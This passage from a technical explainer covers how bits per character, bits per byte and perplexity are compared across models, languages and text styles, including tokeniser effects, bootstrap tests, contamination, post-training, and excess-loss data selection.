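| Weighted perplexity | 2^(L ÷ reference tokens) | 11.0 | 9.4 |

Unlike ordinary perplexity, every measure in the table puts B ahead, because each divides both models' totals by the same number, and taking the exponential doesn't change the order. On a fixed text, characters and bytes always rank models the same way, because BPC is BPB times the number of bytes per character, which depends only on the text.

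The percentage gap in bits is also the same in any unit, with B needing 6.7% fewer. The gap in perplexity varies with the unit, since the same saving lowers word-level perplexity by 20% and byte-level perplexity by 4%. A percentage improvement in perplexity therefore means little without the unit.

### Words and reference tokens

Word-level perplexity dates from models that predicted whole words. To compare a byte-level network with such models, *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) converted its score with the formula

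word-level perplexity = 2^(BPB × bytes ÷ words)

The conversion is fair only if both models had to predict all of the text. Word models commonly replaced rare words with a placeholder. In *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018) point out that replacing more words improves the perplexity but makes the model less useful.

Words are also hard to count in some languages. Thai doesn't put spaces between them, so a program that splits at spaces often returns whole phrases. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) found that GPT-2's tokeniser needs 53.9 tokens for each of these Thai "words", compared with 1.6 for an English word.

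Taylor and McCoy proposed weighted perplexity to keep the familiar scale of token perplexity while removing the effect of different token counts. If a model's own tokeniser cuts the text into n tokens and the reference tokeniser cuts it into r, then

weighted perplexity = (ordinary perplexity)^(n ÷ r)

They used Llama 3's tokeniser as the reference and tested 18 models on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Mixtral's tokeniser produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's, so the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B rose from 4.10 to 4.99 after the correction. Gemma 3 27B's perplexity rose only from 4.74 to 4.90, so it now scored better than Mixtral.

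Mixtral 8x7B's perplexity rose by 21.6%, the largest increase in the test. The size of the increase depends on the model's original perplexity as well as its tokeniser. The larger Mixtral 8x22B has the same token count, but its perplexity rose by only 16.3% because it was lower before the correction. In bits, the correction is 13.8% for both models.

Weighted perplexity ranks models on one text exactly as BPC does, so its advantage is convenience, since evaluation software often reports only token-based figures. For example, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation toolkit, offers perplexity per token or per sample, according to UK AISI's *Perplexity* page. A user can rescale the per-token figure to get weighted perplexity using two token counts. However, readers need to know which tokeniser was the reference, and that tokeniser may split some kinds of text much more finely than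 others.

### What counts as one character

Unicode, the international standard for digital text, gives a number called a code point to each letter, digit, symbol and combining accent. Software usually counts code points as characters. UTF-8, the usual way of storing code points, uses one to four bytes for each. An unaccented English letter takes one byte; a Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew or Arabic letter takes two; and a Chinese, Japanese or Korean character takes three.

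A code point isn't always what a reader would call a character. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) give the example of a word for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar, written as one consonant with three marks attached. It has four code points and takes up 12 bytes. Counting it as one character would give a BPC four times as high as counting code points. Text that looks identical can also have different numbers of code points, since "é" may be a single code point or an "e" followed by a combining accent.

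According to *Apples to Apples?* (2026), the creators of the Pile, a large text collection from 2020, chose bits per byte partly because of this ambiguity. Bytes have since become common in comparisons between tokenisers, though some researchers still use characters. *MDL-Calibrated Significance-Gain Pair Encoding* (2026), for instance, uses BPC as its main measure. A file's byte count is unambiguous, but it depends on how UTF-8 stores each script.

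Suppose a model encodes 1,000 Cyrillic letters in 900 bits. It scores 0.90 BPC but only 0.45 BPB, because the letters take 2,000 bytes in UTF-8. A model that encodes 1,000 English letters in 900 bits scores 0.90 on both. The two models predict equally well per letter, so the difference in BPB comes entirely from UTF-8. Ordinary Cyrillic text averages closer to 1.8 bytes per character than 2, because spaces and most punctuation take one byte.

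The effect can make small models look unusually good. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) reports scores of 0.315 to 0.430 BPB in Telugu, Tamil, Kannada and Malayalam, all below the 0.48 that DeepSeek's model reached on English web pages. Letters in these scripts take three bytes each, so the lowest score, for Malayalam, is close to 0.9 bits per code point.

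Bits per byte is a sound way to compare models within each language, because the test text is fixed. Models trained on one language beat a joint model on this measure in all four languages. The joint model had lower token perplexity in Telugu and Tamil, where its tokeniser split the text into smaller pieces.

### Characters that cost almost nothing

Suppose a piece of code has 1,000 characters, 300 of them indentation spaces. A model predicts the indentation almost perfectly and needs 700 bits for the rest, so it scores 0.70 BPC. If someone removes the indentation and the other predictions stay the same, the score becomes 700 bits over 700 characters, or 1.00. Replacing every four spaces with a tab would give 775 characters and a score of 0.90. Counting bytes instead of characters makes no difference, because spaces and tabs take one byte each.

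This padding can't change which of two models scores better on the same file. If a second model needs 770 bits, its score is 0.07 BPC worse when the character count includes the indentation and 0.10 worse when it doesn't, but the model needs 10% more bits either way. The padding does matter when someone compares code with prose, or deeply indented code with compact code. Licence notices and ruled lines in plain-text tables have the same effect.

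Indentation determines what a Python program does, so deleting it before the test is a flawed remedy. A tester can instead score the original file and report a second figure, which divides the total bits by the file's length without indentation.

Spelling conventions also affect how many characters a word takes. Cotterell and colleagues compare the Czech word "puč" with its German equivalent "Putsch", which uses four letters for a sound that Czech writes with one. If a model needs 12 bits for each word, the Czech word scores 4 bits per character and the German word scores 2.

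### Comparing languages on the same content

To get around these differences, Cotterell and colleagues tested models on translations of the same content. They used Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages, and trained a separate model for each language on matching speeches. With the content held constant, they could compare total bits directly. Dividing every total by the length of the English version puts the results on a familiar scale:

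bits per English character = bits for the translation ÷ characters in the English version

Any other language's character count would work as the divisor, since changing it would only multiply all the scores by a constant. A neural network that predicted single characters had a lower ordinary BPC on French (0.78) than on English (0.85) because the French speeches were longer. Measured per English character, French needed 0.92 bits. By this measure, English was the easiest of the 21 languages and Hungarian was the hardest, at 1.09.

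Petrov and colleagues measured how much text different languages need to express the same content. They used FLORES-200, a set of 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia that human translators put into 200 languages. The middle columns below give some of their length ratios. The last two columns show the scores a model would get if it needed the same number of bits for each translation as for the English, with English at 0.90.

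| Language | Code points, relative to English | Bytes, relative to English | BPC for equal bits | BPB for equal bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Italian | 1.18 | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Bulgarian | 1.04 | 1.89 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Standard Arabic | 0.88 | 1.60 | 1.02 | 0.56 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.65 | 0.97 |
| Shan | 1.42 | 3.94 | 0.63 | 0.23 |

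Neither characters nor bytes give a fair comparison across languages. Characters work well for Bulgarian and badly for Chinese, and the reverse is true of bytes. Counting tokens from a reference tokeniser is no better. GPT-4's tokeniser produces 2.64 times as many tokens for the Bulgarian sentences as for the English ones, so dividing by its token count would make Bulgarian look far easier to predict than it is.

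Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, calculated the byte ratio, which they call the byte premium, for 1,155 languages. It is the number of characters a language needs for the same content multiplied by the number of bytes per character, both relative to English. Georgian has a premium of 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English.

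These ratios are only rough corrections. Arnett and colleagues give Burmese a premium of 5.10 on one collection of translations, whereas Petrov and colleagues found 3.51 on FLORES-200. Most of the extra bytes are also highly predictable. Compressing the text with the standard program gzip reduces a premium of 4.0 to about 1.7. A good model therefore encodes these bytes in few bits, although they still count fully in the divisor.

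Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, extended the translation method to 62 languages with 106 Bibles that shared 25,996 verses. They fitted the formula

bits for sentence i in language j ≈ nᵢ × exp(dⱼ)

Here nᵢ is the amount of information in sentence i and dⱼ is the difficulty of language j. Estimating both together keeps a language from looking easy just because its translation of a hard sentence is missing.

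German was the hardest language to model in both the Bibles and Europarl. Most other languages changed places when Mielke and colleagues switched from a network that read characters to one that read parts of words, so the difficulty depends partly on the model. Cotterell and colleagues had earlier blamed complex word endings, but Mielke and colleagues, using better-tuned models, found no significant link. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, survey the research since then and conclude that gaps between languages often shrink once researchers equalise the encoding, the tokenisation and the amount of training data.

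### Are translations a fair test?

Translations are an unusual style of writing, and many linguists think they are simpler than original text. Cotterell and colleagues warned that this could make the other languages look easier than they are, because many of the speeches were originally in English. Mielke and colleagues tested this by separating original from translated speeches within each language. Original speeches seemed to need about 2.7% more bits, but the models had trained mostly on translations. When Mielke and colleagues trained on equal amounts of each, original speeches needed 0.4% fewer bits, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Translated text is therefore different from original text but not inherently easier, and a model trained mainly on original writing might predict it less well.

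Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, raise a more fundamental objection: two sentences can have the same meaning but contain different amounts of information in Shannon's sense. They compared about 2,000 English news sentences with four German versions of each, two of which were deliberately free paraphrases. For about half the sentences, the English score fell between the lowest and highest German scores, so which language looked easier depended on which German version was used.

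Averages were steadier. With one model per language, the four German sets scored 2.09 to 2.20 BPC, all below the English 2.27. Poelman and de Lhoneux could reverse the result only by picking the hardest German version of every sentence, which gave 2.44. No ordinary translation would be so consistently hard, so their result gives more reason for caution about single sentences and selected test sets than about large samples. *Apples to Apples?* supports this reading, since rankings in its own English–German test were unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled at around 500.

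The main experiment in *Apples to Apples?* compared the units using 50 small models, each trained on parallel text in one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The more characters a language used, the better its BPC rank (a correlation of −0.81), and the correlation between bytes and BPB was stronger (−0.94). Total bits per sentence did not correlate significantly with length in characters or bytes.

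Larger multilingual models showed the same bias. BLOOM's training data contained more Chinese than any other tested language except English, yet Chinese ranked last on both BPC and BPB. The ranking by total bits was consistent with the languages' shares of the training data. This check assumes that more data means better prediction, and total bits still can't distinguish a badly modelled language from one whose sentences carry more information.

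Even when the aim is to compare models and not languages, the unit can matter if the test covers several languages. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports an average of the BPB scores for eight languages, including English and Thai, alongside the separate scores. Suppose models P and Q read 1,000 characters of English and 1,000 of Thai, which take 1,000 and 3,000 bytes:

| | Model P | Model Q |
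|---|---|---|
| Bits for English | 900 | 950 |
| Bits for Thai | 1,000 | 900 |
| Average of the two BPC scores | 0.950 | 0.925 |
| Average of the two BPB scores | 0.617 | 0.625 |

Q has the better average in bits per character, but P does better in bits per byte (BPB). The Thai text has more bytes, so a bit saved on it improves the BPB average only a third as much as a bit saved on the English text. If the tester adds up the bits for both texts before dividing, Q does better in either unit.

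## Comparing two models on the same text

Comparing two models on the same text is the soundest use of bits per character (BPC), because the part of the score that nobody knows cancels out. Each model's expected score is the entropy of the source, H, plus the model's own misfit. For two models with misfits D₁ and D₂,

(H + D₁) − (H + D₂) = D₁ − D₂

When two models are scored on the same text, the expected difference between their scores equals the difference in their misfit, so we can tell which model is closer to the source without knowing the source's entropy, H. This doesn't work when the models are scored on different texts, because the entropies of those texts may differ.

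Small differences in BPC add up over a long text. A difference of 0.02 BPC over a million characters is 20,000 bits, which takes 2,500 bytes off the compressed file. At that difference, the better model's probability for the text doubles relative to the other's every 50 characters. A small difference in score can also be a large relative difference in misfit. If the entropy is 0.46 bits per character, close to the central estimate of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues for web pages, models that score 0.52 and 0.50 have misfits of 0.06 and 0.04, so a 4% difference in score reduces the misfit by a third.

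### Testing whether a gap is real

Two models almost never get identical scores, and a gap on one set of documents might disappear on another set from the same source. The number of characters is a poor guide to this risk, because characters within a document aren't independent. They share a subject, an author and a format, so a model that predicts the first page well will probably predict the rest well too. A million characters from five books are therefore much weaker evidence than a million from a thousand web pages.

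Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured how much the choice of documents affects a model's score. They drew three samples of web pages, each 131 million characters long, from a larger pool and scored 18 models on each sample. A model's score typically varied by about 0.002 BPC between samples. This variation is small, but roughly ten times what one would expect if tokens were independent.

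The models' scores also tended to move together. Sixteen of the 18 averaged 0.001 or 0.002 higher over the three samples than in the main experiment, and none averaged lower. A sample that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others, so the gap between two models' scores varies less than either score does.

A paired bootstrap takes advantage of this by resampling whole documents:

1. Score both models on the same documents and record the bits each model needs for each document.
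2. Subtract one model's bits from the other's, document by document.
3. Draw documents at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear several times and others not at all. Add up their differences and divide by their total number of characters.
4. Repeat the draw several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval for the gap.

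Suppose X is an old model and Y and Z are candidates to replace it. All three score five documents of 10,000 characters each:

| Document | Bits, X | Bits, Y | Bits, Z | Saved by Y | Saved by Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 5,800 | 6,800 | 1,200 | 200 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 6,050 | 5,820 | −50 | 180 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 9,050 | 8,750 | −50 | 250 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 5,050 | 4,830 | −50 | 170 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 8,050 | 7,800 | −50 | 200 |
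| Total | 35,000 | 34,000 | 34,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| BPC | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Y and Z both beat X by 0.020 BPC. Z does better than X on every document, so it leads in every possible resample, by between 0.017 and 0.025. Y's whole lead comes from document 1. A resample of five documents leaves out document 1 with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, and Y is then 0.005 worse than X. In a resample that includes it three times, Y is 0.070 ahead. The 95% interval for Y's lead runs from −0.005 to 0.070, so we can't conclude from these documents that Y is better on this kind of text. Document 1 should be checked, since Y may have trained on a copy of it.

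Without the pairing, we could not detect even Z's steady advantage. X's scores on single documents range from 0.5 to 0.9, so its overall score has a standard error of about 0.07, more than three times the gap.

Five documents are too few for a reliable interval. If the gap between the two models typically varies by 0.05 BPC from one document to the next, it takes about 400 documents of similar length to narrow the interval to ±0.005 BPC.

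Sometimes the resampling unit should be larger than a document. Huang and colleagues point out that code files in the same repository often depend on each other, so a test on code should resample repositories. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses a grouped bootstrap to compare models on the same texts before and after later training, though it measures how well they tell human from AI writing, not BPC.

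The interval accounts only for the choice of documents. Training the same design again from a different random start produces a slightly different model, so showing that one training method beats another takes several runs of each.

### What else has to match

Huang and colleagues used a window of 1,900 tokens and a stride of 512 for every model to keep context lengths similar. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) scored passages of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. The longer passages lowered the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by about 0.017 bits per byte, enough to create or hide a gap of 0.02 between two models.

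The models also have to stop at the same point in the text. Yuan and colleagues cut each text after 1,024 of the model's own tokens, which is about 4,470 bytes for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 4,140 for Gemma 3. The two models therefore score slightly different text, so the entropy no longer cancels exactly. Cutting at a fixed character would avoid this.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before a chatbot draws from them. It should stay at 1 during scoring. The settings file for Tencent's Hunyuan models recommends 0.7 for generating text, but Hunyuan 7B needed 11% more bits per token at that setting than at 1.

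Preprocessing can favour one model even when both read identical characters. Academic papers, for instance, may come as LaTeX source, Markdown or text extracted from a PDF, and a model does best on the format it trained on. In an extreme case, *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of how well models fit many kinds of text, reports perplexities of 14 and 391,171 on two collections of academic text with overlapping contents but different processing. The second figure is worse than random guessing from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

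### Copies of the test text in the training data

A model that trained on the test text, or on near copies of it, gets a lower score than it would on new text from the same source. A little of this contamination is enough to make a comparison misleading. Suppose a model scores 0.70 BPC on new text and 0.05 on documents it has memorised. If memorised documents make up 3% of the test text, its overall score is 0.97 × 0.70 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.68, which is 0.02 lower even though the model is no better at predicting new text.

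The benefit of training on the test text depends on how much of it the model memorised. The Parameter Golf entries that had trained on most of the test documents beat the valid record by only about 0.013 bits per byte, probably because such small models can memorise little text. A large model that has trained on the same page many times can reproduce much more of it.

Near copies also help a model predict a text. A news site may reprint an agency's story under a new headline, or a programmer may copy a project and change a few files. A model that has memorized the original needs many bits only where the copy differs. Even a summary of an article contains names and numbers that would otherwise be hard to predict.

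However, some repetition is normal in the source. New software projects carry the same licence notices as old ones, and a model should get credit for predicting them. Deleting every familiar passage would leave text that is harder to predict than the source.

Developers can search their own training data for test text. *Paloma* does this with a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that never misses an exact match but occasionally reports a false one. The filter stores the test set's paragraphs, and a program removes every training document that contains a matching paragraph, though code is exempt. This method misses a paragraph if even one word has changed. Searching for shorter runs of shared words catches more near copies but also flags more unrelated text.

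Outside testers rarely have the training data, so they look for traces of it in the model's probabilities. Huang and colleagues used Min-K% Prob, which averages the surprisal of the 20% of tokens in a passage to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Unfamiliar text nearly always contains a few surprising tokens, so an unusually low average suggests that the model was trained on the passage.

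Huang and colleagues applied this check to benchmark questions. Alibaba's Qwen models had far lower averages than any other model on two sets of maths problems, so the researchers left them out when they related maths scores to BPC. The check is less conclusive for a BPC comparison, because a better model also assigns higher probability to hard tokens, which lowers its average. A low average is suspicious only if it is much lower than the model's general ability would suggest.

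If Y leads X by 0.05 bits per character on articles from 2023 but by only 0.01 on similar articles written after both models finished training, much of Y's lead on the older articles probably comes from training on them or others like them.

### From *Paloma* to fresh text

*Paloma* set out to control these problems during training. It divides its test text into domains, such as nytimes.com and the Reddit forum r/depression. The first version had 585 domains and a later one had 546, from 16 sources. It asks for five controls:

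- Remove training documents that overlap with the test set.
- Train every model on its data in the same order.
- Sample enough test text from each domain for a stable score.
- Use one tokeniser for all models, or else compare them in bits per byte.
- Split documents into windows in the same way.

Anyone can submit results, and the benchmark groups them by which controls they followed. Under the same controls, researchers can train several models on different data and attribute differences in the results to the data. But the training controls can't be applied to a model that a company has already released, and newer models may well have trained on test text that has been public for years.

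Most current comparisons of released models therefore change the test text instead. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* collects recent text from 14 sources, including code, scientific papers, news, fan fiction and Wikipedia. It reports compressed size as a percentage of the original, which converts easily to bits per byte. In late November 2026, Google's Gemma 4 31B led with an average of 0.503, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B at 0.522.

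The average gives every source equal weight. Two Wikipedia sets, BBC news and fan fiction account for 86% of Gemma's lead, while Qwen does better on all four sets of arXiv preprints. The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals.

New text can repeat text that a model was trained on, because new code projects include old code and new articles quote old ones. Uncheatable Eval therefore goes too far in describing its tests as immune to data leaks. A newly collected web page may also be years old, which is a weakness of the pages that Huang and colleagues took from a crawl in autumn 2023. Using new text rules out most exact copies of training data, but it favours models trained on more recent data, which are more likely to know the latest names and events.

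Fresh text also stops being a fair test once later models can train on it. The tester then has to collect a new set and score every model again. The new set has a different entropy, so a new model's score on it can't be fairly compared with an old model's score on the old set.

A developer can avoid this by keeping its test text private. OpenAI scored 13 of its models on a fixed set of files from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The files can stay the same for years, but outsiders can't repeat the test or check how much related code the models trained on.

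### Why later training makes scores worse

These comparisons all use base models, which have only been through pretraining, where a model learns to predict raw text. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or reasoner, usually through example dialogues and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic checkers rate highly. Post-training can make a model much more useful while making its BPC worse.

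Pretraining reduces surprisal on existing text, so it reduces misfit directly. RL raises the probability of answers that earn rewards, and since probabilities add up to one, other text loses probability.

Suppose that at some point in a text, writers choose one word 60% of the time and another 40%. A base model that assigns exactly those probabilities needs an average of 0.97 bits to encode the word. If post-training pushes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the average rises to 1.42 bits. The model still prefers the same word, and more consistent choices may make it a better assistant.

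*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports this shift in models trained on problems with checkable answers. As training went on, the models gave lower probability to solutions the base model had generated, including correct ones.

The loss extends to ordinary text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF versions had higher perplexity on all nine collections of text, even conversations with assistants. Fine-tuning both versions on the same kind of text as the test didn't close the gap. When the RLHF models continued their own writing, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models.

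The effect can be larger in newer models. Yuan and colleagues' results imply that post-training raised the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from about 0.63 to 0.78 bits per byte. That is slightly worse than the 0.77 of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has about a twentieth of the parameters. Yuan and colleagues attribute the larger increases in recent models to heavier RL, but the models they compared also differ in other ways. Instruction data alone changed the score by less than 0.001 when ByteDance added it during pretraining.

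A model can score worse on bits per character without a proportional loss of abilities. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) compared reasoning models with their base models task by task. Forgetting was generally low, but moderate for knowledge and large for questions about culture. The main exception was a Qwen maths model, which did badly mostly because it followed the prompts poorly.

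Controlled experiments show that developers can limit the damage to BPC, though sometimes performance elsewhere suffers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, used RL to train a model of 760 million parameters on maths problems. Under the usual procedure, the model's loss rose on held-out text of the kind it had trained on just before RL. When they mixed text of that kind into the RL stage, as up to 5% of tokens, the loss fell below the base model's. Maths accuracy hardly changed, but coding accuracy fell.

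Song and colleagues also tried two remedies that hurt reasoning more. A strong penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities limited the rise in loss but substantially reduced maths accuracy. In a smaller model, adding pretraining text during RL lowered the loss on such text, but reasoning got worse in most comparisons.

*zip2zip++* (2026), which presents a method for shortening token sequences, reports a similar trade-off from adding a stage of training on raw text before instruction training. In four runs, the score on Wikipedia articles improved from 0.729 bits per byte to between 0.708 and 0.727, while accuracy on school maths problems fell from 68% to between 61% and 64%. A post-trained model may therefore beat another on BPC because its developer mixed in more raw text, even if the model is a weaker assistant.

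The usual solution is to score models before post-training. Huang et al. and Uncheatable Eval test only base models, and Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) also leaves out the effects of RL in its figures for Anthropic's models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* scores the base model behind each of 19 reasoning models, using text from after all the models' knowledge cutoffs. Outsiders can do this only if the developer releases the base model. OpenAI did not release one for gpt-oss, nor did Microsoft for Phi-4.

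## Comparing a model's fit to different styles of text

A model that scores 0.50 bits per character (BPC) on legal text and 1.60 on poetry doesn't necessarily fit poetry worse. Contracts repeat standard clauses, while poets often choose words that readers won't expect, so even a perfect model would probably need more bits per character for the poems. If legal text has entropy H₁ and the model's misfit on it is D₁, and H₂ and D₂ are the same quantities for poetry, the gap between the scores is

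(H₂ + D₂) − (H₁ + D₁) = (H₂ − H₁) + (D₂ − D₁)

Entropy cancels when we compare two models' scores on the same text, but a comparison of one model's scores on two texts includes any difference between the texts' entropies. That difference could account for the entire gap of 1.10, and the model could even fit the legal text worse.

Several studies suggest that entropy varies by style. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the previous two tokens narrow down the next one more in clinical text than in web pages, because clinical text follows templates. *No Model Required* (2026) compared two entropy estimates on 200 documents written by GPT-4o, one based on token probabilities and one that needs no language model. The two estimates rose together at the same rate in all four kinds of text, but from different baselines, with creative and conversational writing more varied than scientific writing.

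Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, found the lowest entropy rates in children's stories, higher ones in fiction and the highest in modern poetry. They tried to explain the differences by how the texts are organised. A language model split each text into coherent chunks, then split those chunks again, and so on down to single tokens. The chunk sizes best matched random splitting into at most three parts for human-written children's stories, four for fiction and six for poetry. Random splitting into at most four parts has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the 2.56 they measured from Llama 3.3 70B's predictions on 925 Reddit stories. This agreement is hard to interpret, because the 2.5 figure comes from counting the ways to divide a text and ignores the choice of words.

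Agreement between models doesn't prove that texts differ in entropy either. *Institutional Books* (2026), which processes scanned books, found that the scores of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters were highly predictive of those of the 14-billion-parameter version. We would expect this if some texts are inherently less predictable, but also if the same texts were unlike the training data of both models, which are related.

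### Subtracting a reference model's score

The usual remedy is to score a reference model on the same texts and subtract its score. The result, called the excess loss, equals the model's misfit minus the reference's, because both scores on a style include that style's entropy, which cancels in the subtraction. The table uses two references, R and S. S was trained on much more literature than R.

| | Legal text | Poetry |
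|---|---|---|
| Model's BPC | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| R's BPC | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Excess over R | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| S's BPC | 0.48 | 1.45 |
| Excess over S | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Relative to R, the model has more room to improve on legal text than on poetry, even though its raw score on legal text is 1.10 lower. Relative to S, it has more room to improve on poetry. Both comparisons are correct, because each excess measures the distance to a particular reference and R is itself a poor model of poetry.

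A reference's misfit can't be negative, so the model's own misfit is at least as large as its excess over the reference, leaving aside sampling error. The best reference for each style gives the most informative minimum, so using both R and S is better than using either alone. The model's misfit is at least 0.05 on legal text, based on R, and at least 0.15 on poetry, based on S. The true misfit could be larger than these minimums. If every available model was trained on little poetry, the excess on poetry will be small even if the model's misfit is large.

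All the controls for comparing two models also apply here. For example, if the reference model was trained on copies of the legal test documents but not the poems, the excess on legal text will be too large.

One could avoid references by extrapolating each style's entropy from how loss falls as models grow, as *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) did for several kinds of data. But *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) points out that the constant the loss curve approaches can include misfit as well as entropy. Even an infinitely large model with unlimited training learns the mixture of text it was given, which may differ from the style being tested. The constant also depends on how much context the models see. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it at 0.593 bits per byte when models saw at most 512 bytes, compared with 0.46 in their main estimate.

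### The Pile's component comparison

In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) used excess loss to find out which kinds of text GPT-3 had learned least well. The Pile is an 825-gibibyte collection with 22 components, including court opinions, scientific papers, code and chat logs. The ideal reference would have been a model of GPT-3's size trained on the whole collection. They couldn't afford that, so they used a much smaller model that they had trained on the Pile.

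GPT-3 beat this small model on most components simply because it was larger. To allow for that, Gao and colleagues measured everything relative to a baseline, OpenWebText2, a set of web pages linked from Reddit that closely resembles GPT-3's training data. Their formula, with L for the score in bits per byte, is

Δ = (L of GPT-3 on the component − L of GPT-3 on the baseline) − (L of the Pile model on the component − L of the Pile model on the baseline)

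Rearranging the terms shows that Δ is GPT-3's excess loss on the component minus its excess loss on the baseline. A positive Δ means GPT-3's lead over the small model was narrower on the component than on ordinary web pages, or had disappeared. The table applies the formula to their published scores. The last column replaces the reference with a model they trained on CC-100, a filtered collection of web pages.

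| Component | GPT-3 | Pile model | Δ, Pile model as reference | Δ, CC-100 model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText2 | 0.624 | 0.994 | 0 | 0 |
| Books3 (books) | 0.705 | 1.073 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| FreeLaw (US court opinions) | 0.601 | 0.698 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 0.770 | 0.795 | +0.35 | −0.45 |
| GitHub (code) | 0.564 | 0.560 | +0.37 | −0.49 |
| DM Mathematics (generated problems) | 2.023 | 1.521 | +0.87 | −0.56 |

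GPT-3's Δ of +0.27 on court opinions suggests that it fitted legal writing worse than web pages, even though its raw score was lower on court opinions. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern for research writing, patents, code and mathematics. Δ was near zero for books, Wikipedia and general web pages, which makes sense because GPT-3 had trained on similar text. Gao and colleagues expected that a model of GPT-3's size would do much better on research and software if it trained on the Pile.

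Using the CC-100 model as the reference reverses the signs for scientific papers, code and mathematics. The filter used to build CC-100 removed pages that were very unlike Wikipedia, and the Pile stores scientific papers as LaTeX source. The CC-100 model scored 1.82 on these papers, so GPT-3 looks excellent by comparison. The sign for court opinions is positive with either reference, which makes that finding more reliable.

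The formula also assumes that a larger model should save the same number of bits on every kind of text. This is a demanding standard for code, since GPT-3 would have had to score 0.19 bits per byte on GitHub to get a Δ of zero. GPT-3 needed 37% fewer bits than the Pile model on OpenWebText2, 14% fewer on court opinions, 3% fewer on scientific papers and slightly more on code. These percentages rank the kinds of text in the same order as Δ, so the assumption doesn't seem to be driving the results. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of improvement with size may differ between kinds of text. They also warn that some documents may appear in both the training and test parts of the Pile, which would favour the Pile model.

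### Choosing training data by excess loss

Developers also use excess loss to decide what a model should train on. If they picked the text with the highest raw loss, they would collect a lot of noise. Consider three passages:

| Passage | Model's BPC | Reference's BPC | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar licence notice | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Random hexadecimal codes | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Explanation of a new technique | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

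The model has already learned the licence notice, and no model can learn to predict random codes. Only the explanation is worth more training.

*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) introduced this rule as RHO-LOSS, for models that predict labels. RHO-LOSS subtracts the loss of a reference model trained on separate data from the current model's loss, then trains on the examples with the largest differences in each batch. The idea appeared earlier in language modelling. According to *DoReMi* (2023), a method Moore and Lewis published in 2010 chose text by the difference in loss between a model trained on the target kind of text and one trained on raw text.

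DoReMi calculates excess loss for each kind of text and gives more weight in training to the kinds where it is high. Its reference model has the same size and design as the model it is compared with, so their losses are on a similar scale and avoid the mismatch that Gao and colleagues had to correct for. *Rho-1* (2024) calculates excess loss for each token and trains only on the tokens it selects.

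Later work has found it difficult to choose the reference. *BLADE* (2026) argues that a fixed reference becomes less useful as the model learns, because once the model catches up with the reference, the excess no longer shows what remains to be learned. BLADE therefore updates the reference during training. *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested the method on models that forecast series of numbers. Training on a selected 80% of the data gave better results than training on all of it. However, selecting data with a reference that had worked for one model design was no better than random selection for another.

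*Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) tested a related method that compares training updates instead of losses. Changing only the data used to prepare the reference changed which 500 examples the method ranked highest. Pairs of these lists shared between 7% and 67% of their examples, and the resulting models scored between 57.35 and 62.57 on a question-answering test. Training on all the data gave 62.25, so selecting examples with a poor reference was worse than not selecting at all.

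### Rewriting the same content

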